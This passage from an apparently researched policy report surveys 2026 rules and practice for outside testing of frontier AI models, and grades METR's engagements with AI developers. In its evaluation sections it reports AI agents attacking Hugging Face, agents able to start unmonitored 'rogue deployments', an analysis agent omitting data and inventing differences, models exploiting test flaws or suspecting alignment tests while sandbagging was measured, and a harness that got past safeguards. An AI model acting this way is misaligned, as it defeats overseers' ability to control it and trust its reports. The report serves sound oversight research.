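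The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

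A developer that relies on either exception has to justify this in a report to the EU's AI Office. So for signatories, outside testing is roughly "comply or explain", the middle of the three strengths of standard practice. But the public may never see the explanation. The first exception could also cover many releases. Of the seven models or updates that OpenAI documented in the autumn of 2026, several were smaller or refreshed versions of a model it had already assessed, and a developer could plausibly argue that such versions are no more dangerous than the original.

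No official has to approve a release in Europe, and the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But from 2 August 2026, the Act gives the Commission powers to demand information, evaluate a model itself and request its withdrawal. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the code can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

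By August 2025, six of the twelve developers counted in the previous section had signed the whole code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which contains the testing terms. Meta refused to sign, and the four Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories. Seven of the twelve (58%) had therefore promised outside testing. Of those seven, only OpenAI and Anthropic have a named evaluator on record for a 2026 model. Meta also has one, although it didn't sign. Nobody has shown that the other five signatories lack an evaluator.

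### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would comply by truthfully reporting that. This is weaker than the European code because the company need not give a reason, but more useful in another way because the answer is public. For the models it covers, the law should gradually replace the "not stated" entries in a count of developers with a yes or a no.

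The law also makes large developers keep some of their own promises. Each must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If it breaks that framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that writes "outside evaluators will test every flagship model" must therefore have those tests done, unless it changes the framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days. This gives company lawyers an incentive to prefer vaguer wording. Still, the safety policies that METR compared in 2025 are better evidence now than when they were only statements of intent.

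New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers to report serious safety incidents.

California may go further. In October, News From The States (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* that the state wanted mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong.

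### The federal order and the September accord

The administration shelved an earlier draft of the 2 June order after White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation, according to the accounting firm EY. The version Trump signed focuses on hacking. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They then had to design a framework under which developers "may—but are not required to" give the government early access, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) puts it.

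The order's 30 days of access come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government can help to choose (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026)). Public release might come later. The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

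*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported that officials had finished the framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the framework who said that it exempts models with downloadable weights. The argument for the exemption is that open models are still less capable than the best closed ones. But a check before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

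In early September the text of the AI review framework was still secret, and a coalition of groups from left and right was asking to see it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had seen it and open-source developers mostly hadn't. Outsiders cannot check whether a company follows rules that only the company and the government have read.

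The accord of 29 September is more public and covers more than hacking. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, signed it. They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

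The accord had no dates at first, but the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no date for completing the audits.

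If all six signatories meet the first deadline, five of the twelve developers in the count will have an external auditor under contract. The sixth, Nvidia, is not in the count. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Having an auditor would be a real change for xAI, which named no outside evaluator in its 2025 entry. But hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor can see. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls work in general, so a company could comply fully and still release a model that no outsider had tested.

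The Paris Call is looser because its signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, had signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

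### The releases Washington interrupted in June 2026

No one in the American government can formally stop a release because it lacks a safety check. But ten days after the executive order was issued, the government forced two models off the market.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had also finished pre-release testing with the government, according to the source cited in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials to report how it had got past the model's safeguards. At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes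 to withdraw the models or face licensing restrictions.

The Commerce Department then told Anthropic by letter to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The ban would have applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

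The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic said that officials had not identified specific concerns. It believed the jailbreak was narrow and would also work on rival models such as GPT-5.5, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune (2026)).

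Next, in late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

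Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government restored access to Mythos that same day for more than 100 American institutions. By 1 July the government had ended the remaining restrictions on Anthropic. A week later it lifted the limits on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI planned the model's general release for 9 July.

OpenAI described its delay as voluntary and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (Cybersecurity Dive). A White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

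The official was right that the executive order creates no licensing power. But the order's disclaimer doesn't remove powers that agencies already have, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls. OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to a request after seeing a rival lose its best models overnight. It seems that in June 2026 the US government could delay a release if it wanted to, and that the companies knew this.

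That still falls short of making safety verification a condition of release. Anthropic's testing with the government didn't protect it from the order, and the government has not published any standard that would have. The company that triggered the order was an investor and business partner acting outside any formal scheme. Officials used a blunt measure, did not fully explain why, and dropped it within three weeks. A developer planning its next release could learn more from this about the need to stay on good terms with the White House than about which tests to commission.

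Much of the account of the first intervention also depends on unnamed sources, especially the claims that Anthropic had finished government testing and that nobody objected. The Commerce Department's letter, the shutdown and OpenAI's limited preview are better supported, because officials or the companies confirmed them.

### Bills that would make checks compulsory

Three bills in Congress would replace this improvised power with one established by law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The next table lists the bills alongside a plan from Amodei and a proposed standards body that three companies want to run themselves. "Not checked" means the same there as in the count of developers.

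| Proposal and status in early December 2026 | Who is covered | Who checks | Before or after release | Who can stop a release | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | Developers of advanced AI | Independent verification organisations | Not checked | The new regulator | The regulator can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, new bill | Developers of advanced AI | Independent verification organisations | Before | The new regulator | No approval, so no release |
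| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Developers of advanced AI | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal deployment or release | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block the release |
| Amodei's plan, an outline | Frontier developers | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | Not checked | The government could block risky training | Not checked |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Companies that join | Auditors it certifies | Before | Nobody so far | Powers not set out |

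Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which every advanced model needs approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That comparison is a bit generous to the current approach, since a licensing law would have to specify who decides and on what grounds. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

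The SAFE AI Act would impose the closest oversight. Government staff would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally, a stage that the other American instruments mostly don't cover. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. At the pace of releases in 2026, several generations of models could come out in those 18 months.

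The bills disagree on whether government staff or private organisations should do the testing. Private organisations usually depend on the companies for access, and some also depend on them for income. Government testers have neither problem, but an administration that wants a model on the market, or wants to punish its maker, might pressure them. Critics already have that worry about the existing federal centre and its informal reports to the White House.

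The prospects for all three are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11, including one that would require outside audits of advanced developers, had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

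Anthropic has argued for more than one kind of law. In October, a leak revealed a draft federal bill that it had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The November plan is clearly stronger than the leaked bill on the power to block. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry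 shapes for its own benefit.

### Whether the industry could regulate itself

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under the proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

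Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a version of this, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors.

The best argument for an industry body is practical. Testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power and scarce specialists, most of whom already work for private companies. Hassabis wrote that the money would probably have to come mostly from industry (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). That is hard to dispute when the federal testing centre has $10 million a year. An industry body could also start sooner than a regulator that needs an act of Congress. And if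 all the leading companies joined, a careful developer would no longer bear the cost of outside checks alone.

Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA itself. The planned authority has none of this yet, which is the most important weakness in the comparison between the two. Stan reports that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but gave up on it for now when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without compulsory membership, a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

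The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) supports the general idea and describes how it could fail. Its three authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute. They compare a body funded by the companies it tests to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose debt they graded and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. It would also have no settled science of testing to apply. They propose that companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but that none of their money should go towards deciding what counts as safe.

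Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks after that report, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which lets each company choose its own auditor. So Meta does not seem to object to outside audits themselves, though it has an interest in keeping its competitors from setting the terms.

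Others think no industry body would be enough. On 16 September, organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). They argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". One signer, FAR.AI, is paid to test models and would probably gain work from such a rule. The argument is still sound, and the FINRA model partly supports it, since FINRA works only because the law backs it.

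A reasonable compromise would let an industry body write test methods and certify auditors while a public agency kept the power to block a release. Hassabis's version could develop into that, but the one the companies were planning in September would need substantial additions first.

### An audit law that few employers visibly followed

Compulsory audits can fail too, as measurements from New York City show. The city's Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

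For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so under 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace an employer's judgement or substantially assist it. In practice, each employer decides whether its own tool meets that description. An employer with no report on its website might be ignoring the law, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might not use such a tool. Nobody outside the company can tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem. Employers also have a motive to read the definition narrowly, because anyone suing for discrimination could use a published audit with bad numbers as evidence.

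Enforcement didn't make up for this. New York's State Comptroller, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Some of the AI policies have the same gap, although frontier models are very different to audit from hiring tools, and AI developers are easier to watch because there are far fewer of them than employers in New York. The threshold for a "covered frontier model" under the June executive order is classified, so if a company releases a model without a government test, the public can't know whether the model fell below the threshold or the company declined the test. Europe's exception for "similarly safe" models creates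 much the same problem for the public, although the AI Office does get an explanation. California's law avoids the problem for large developers by requiring them to disclose in their reports if they used no outside evaluators.

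## Judging what the evaluators could see and how independent they were

A developer could probably satisfy California's disclosure rule by naming its evaluator and describing the work in a few sentences. To decide how far to trust the result, readers also need to know the terms of the engagement, such as what the evaluators could see, how long they had and what the company could keep out of their report. METR now publishes many of these terms, so three of its 2026 engagements make good test cases.

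### How to grade an engagement

The first step in judging an evaluation is to write down the claim being evaluated, for example that a company would notice if its own AI agents began working against it. The second is to answer eight questions using what the evaluator and the developer have put on record.

| Question | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the evaluators run the model? | Yes, every model the claim covers | Some of the models, or only the public version | No, they saw the developer's results |
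| Could they read its reasoning? | In full, for a complete set of cases or cases they chose | In part, or for cases the developer picked | No |
| What could they learn inside the company? | Most relevant documents and data, plus interviews | Selected documents, or data on request | Public documents only |
| How long did they have? | Months | Weeks | Days |
| Who set the questions? | The evaluator | Both sides together | The developer |
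| Who could redact or withdraw? | Nobody, except on narrow security grounds | The developer, but the evaluator can say so | The developer, and readers may never know |
| Who paid? | Nobody connected with the developer | The developer gave free use of its models, or a fee that didn't depend on the result | The developer, with a fee it could withhold |
| What did the public get? | Methods, limits and most of the evidence | Conclusions and some of the evidence | A summary by the developer |

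Adding up the grades as points would be misleading, because an evaluator with six months but no access to the model can't say much about what the model can do. It is better to identify which rows a claim depends on, and to trust the claim no more than the weakest of those rows allows. A claim about a model's abilities depends mostly on running the model for long enough, while a claim that a company followed its own rules depends on access to documents and staff. Redaction matters for almost every claim, because a company that can remove bad findings without readers knowing can make any evaluation look reassuring.

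The model's reasoning has its own row because a model can give a good answer for a bad reason, such as suspecting a test. Evaluators may lose this kind of evidence. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company's apparent changes could make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to repeat.

An evaluation that scores poorly on time can still be useful if its question is narrow. In early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks would be far too short to show that there were no others.

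### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report had the broadest scope of the three engagements. METR tested the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw some non-public information, including how the companies used those models themselves. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could deliberately cause harm there. It concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

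The exercise does well on access. METR could run the models, read their chains of thought and decide for itself how to frame the risk. The terms took some negotiating, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on the agreements.

The terms for publication were weaker. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used, according to the METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Companies could also leave the exercise silently. All four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. This option probably made it easier to recruit companies for something nobody had tried before, and it may have been justified once. It would be a bad permanent term, because companies with the worst results are the most likely to use it.

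### Six days at OpenAI in July and August

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July it agreed to an independent investigation by METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt was on contract to METR. The three published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

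According to The Decoder, METR had recently said that anyone conducting such an investigation should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for signs of where the behaviour came from. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

The inquiry that METR published in August was the narrower kind. The investigators spent six days on site, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They couldn't run the research model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems, but they could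 ask for more, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. Six of the seven closely matched questions METR had already proposed for such cases, so OpenAI did not simply write the exam. But several important topics were out of bounds:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
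- how it arose in training
- how well the company's safeguards worked
- the full extent of the security breach
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good

A company could do well on all seven agreed questions and still have a serious problem with any of these. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before the company published it, and did not check its claims.

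METR said it substantially expanded and revised its findings with each repeat visit. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, they got 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search designed to catch every agent involved in the relevant communication. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and from this estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had kept to the two days originally planned, METR's public account would have rested on a much smaller set of transcripts that the company had picked.

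The investigators had to trust OpenAI's attestation that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign otherwise. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself involved in the incident. These produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. They caught one analysis agent omitting a large amount of data from an early chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They found no case of the model lying to them but could not rule it out. METR said the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. That is surely true, but a model's analysis of an incident it was involved in is still odd evidence to rely on. Evaluators of future models will often be in the same position.

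OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report had over a hundred raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published report to thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from redactions it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, which gives readers much more reason to trust the published report than if METR had said nothing.

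### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The third engagement examined a company's internal information most deeply, and its public report left out the most. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. That is roughly 27 person-weeks, compared with less than four on site for the August inquiry.

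METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

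Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want to know how a leading company speeds up its research. But the same redactions would also suit a company that wanted to avoid argument about its conclusions, and an outside reader can't tell the two motives apart. Trusting an evaluator with a good record is reasonable, but readers have to accept METR's judgement without being able to check the best evidence for it.

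A companion paper, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), shows what evaluators learned from internal access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident in the private version, where it put the central estimate at just under two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

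The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic had tied one of its early-warning thresholds to accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Nobody could have made that comparison from the public report alone.

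### The three compared

| | Frontier Risk Report, May | Hugging Face inquiry, August | Research acceleration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Strong: top internal models at four companies | Middling: GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model | Not checked |
| Reading its reasoning | Strong | Strong by the third visit | Not checked |
| Inside the company | Middling: some non-public information | Middling: nine researchers, data on request | Strong: private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews |
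| Time | Middling: February to March | Weak: six days on site | Strong: eleven weeks |
| Who set the questions | Strong: METR, under negotiated agreements | Middling: seven agreed questions, dates set by OpenAI | Not checked |
| Redaction and withdrawal | Weak: companies approved non-public evidence and could leave silently | Middling: OpenAI could redact, METR could say so | Middling: Anthropic could redact, METR could say so |
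| Who paid | Middling: free use of models | Middling: about $400,000 of free use | Middling: free use of models |
| What the public got | Middling: a public report after private ones | Strong: methods, limits and detailed findings | Middling: conclusions without most of the best evidence |
| Check before a release | No | No | No |

None of the three was a pre-release check. The May report covered models that companies were already using internally. The August inquiry followed an incident. The November assessment covered the speed of a company's research and did not judge the models Anthropic released four days later. METR did evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI deployed it, so that evaluation counts as a pre-release check.

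This makes it harder to say whether outside verification is becoming standard practice. A count of releases tested by outsiders would include a shallow two-week test of a finished model but miss some of the deepest outside work of 2026. Work outside the release cycle may well be more useful for some risks, especially those that arise while a company uses a model internally. But a developer shouldn't be able to cite a deep review of its research as proof that outsiders checked its latest product.

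Redaction terms improved across the three engagements. In May a company could withdraw without readers learning of it. In August and November METR could tell readers when a company had cut something, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. The engagements had different purposes, so this may not be a trend, but METR now describes this kind of disclosure as part of its general approach to risk assessment.

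### The rules OpenAI proposed for its evaluators

OpenAI has published two documents on how outside checks should work. The first, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026), is mostly about test design. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are testing a claim that a model has an ability, that a safeguard holds, or that one model does better than another.

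Each claim needs a different "harness", OpenAI's word for the tools, prompts, memory and control software around a model. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator should give both the same harness or the same fixed set of harnesses. To measure the most one model can do, the evaluator should build the strongest harness that a capable user would have. A test of safeguards should match the strongest attacker the claim covers. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's coding tool to build a harness for attacks. The harness used the same trick to get past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. A test with plain prompts might have missed that trick.

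Evaluators should report the claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked that the result was valid. OpenAI would make this reporting subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", which is a large exception if the company decides what is confidential.

OpenAI has a stake in how its own models are judged, but much of the playbook's advice goes against its immediate interest, because stronger attacks and better harnesses make a model look more dangerous. The more serious limitation is that OpenAI, as it says in a footnote, isn't trying to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning whether a model tends to act against its developers' intentions. METR's work in May and August was about misalignment.

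The second document, from 22 September, sets out four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for how they should do so, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One area is independent assessment of the company's safety cases, from training and evaluation to internal use and release. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether the training rewards deception. Another area is the safeguards, which assessors would attack with grey-box access. OpenAI also wants realistic, authorised tests of how agents interact with the controls meant to contain them.

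The principles give a developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and let the developer request redactions. This delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a vulnerability before anyone can fix it helps attackers. It makes good sense for a jailbreak, but less for a finding that a company's public report is misleading, because there is no vulnerability to fix and the delay mostly helps the company. Whether the delay is reasonable also depends heavily on whether the company can release the model in the meantime.

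A right to request redactions is weaker than the control OpenAI had in August, when it could remove almost any non-public detail from METR's report. By November OpenAI had also added protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and "cool off periods" for its embedded assessors.

### Why good access can still give weak evidence

A company can give outside evaluators access, but they may still learn little that would change anyone's mind. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this obvious objection in its title.

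Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, made a version of this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), speaking for herself. She wrote that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about loss of control that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

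The November assessment partly supports Cotra. Even with eleven weeks and a great deal of internal data, METR judged that Anthropic's true rate of improvement could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Its main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

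But the objection is a reason to improve the methods, not to deny access. Without access, METR couldn't have known that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to two than its public statement implied. Access also let METR learn how wide the uncertainty was, which is useful if the alternative is a confident number from the company.

#### Tests that find only a lower bound

A failed attempt to make a model do something dangerous doesn't prove that the model can't do it, because someone with more money, patience or better software might succeed. OpenAI notes in its playbook that when the AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget the institute tried. If it had stopped at 10 million, its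 result would have been accurate for that budget but would have greatly underestimated what an attacker could do.

Evaluators should therefore call such a result a lower bound. A claim that a model is safe because it lacks an ability needs an upper bound, which this method can't provide. The best available substitute is to show that performance levelled off as the budget grew, and to compare that budget with what a realistic attacker could spend.

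Other errors push scores up. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR discounted those where the model had exploited a flaw in the test. A model may also have seen the answers in training. Scores can be too low if a model refuses to attempt a task or if a broken task is impossible to solve.

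A test that makes a model look less capable than it is can still support a finding of danger, but not a finding of safety. The reverse holds for a test that makes the model look more capable than it is. Readers therefore have most reason to be suspicious when a test's likely error favors the developer's preferred conclusion.

#### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its deployment. The model still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. On the face of it, this is very reassuring.

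Apollo then read the model's reasoning. The model showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the cases where it had a motive to underperform, and in none of the comparison cases. It may therefore have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it suspected a test. These explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone. Apollo knew about the second only because OpenAI had given it access to the reasoning, which is the best argument for that row of the grading table.

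If a model suspects it is being tested, that mostly weakens the evidence from good results, since harmful behaviour is, if anything, more worrying when the model suspects a test. More capable models will presumably get better at spotting tests, so clean results should count for less over time unless evaluators can make their tests harder to recognise.

#### Reports that leave out the method

Readers can only discount a result for these errors if the evaluator explains how it got the result. For example, Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the risk from automated AI research was low, based partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR reviewed how Anthropic had done the survey and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own earlier research had found that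 people answer such surveys unreliably. METR (2026) wrote publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

If Anthropic had given only its conclusion, or METR had said only that it disagreed, an outsider could only have chosen which of them to trust. An evaluator's report should likewise give at least the budget, the model version, how far the evaluator pushed the model, and how many results the evaluator threw out and why. A report that says only that experts found no serious problem deserves very little weight, even if the experts were excellent and had every kind of access.

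### Ties between evaluators and developers

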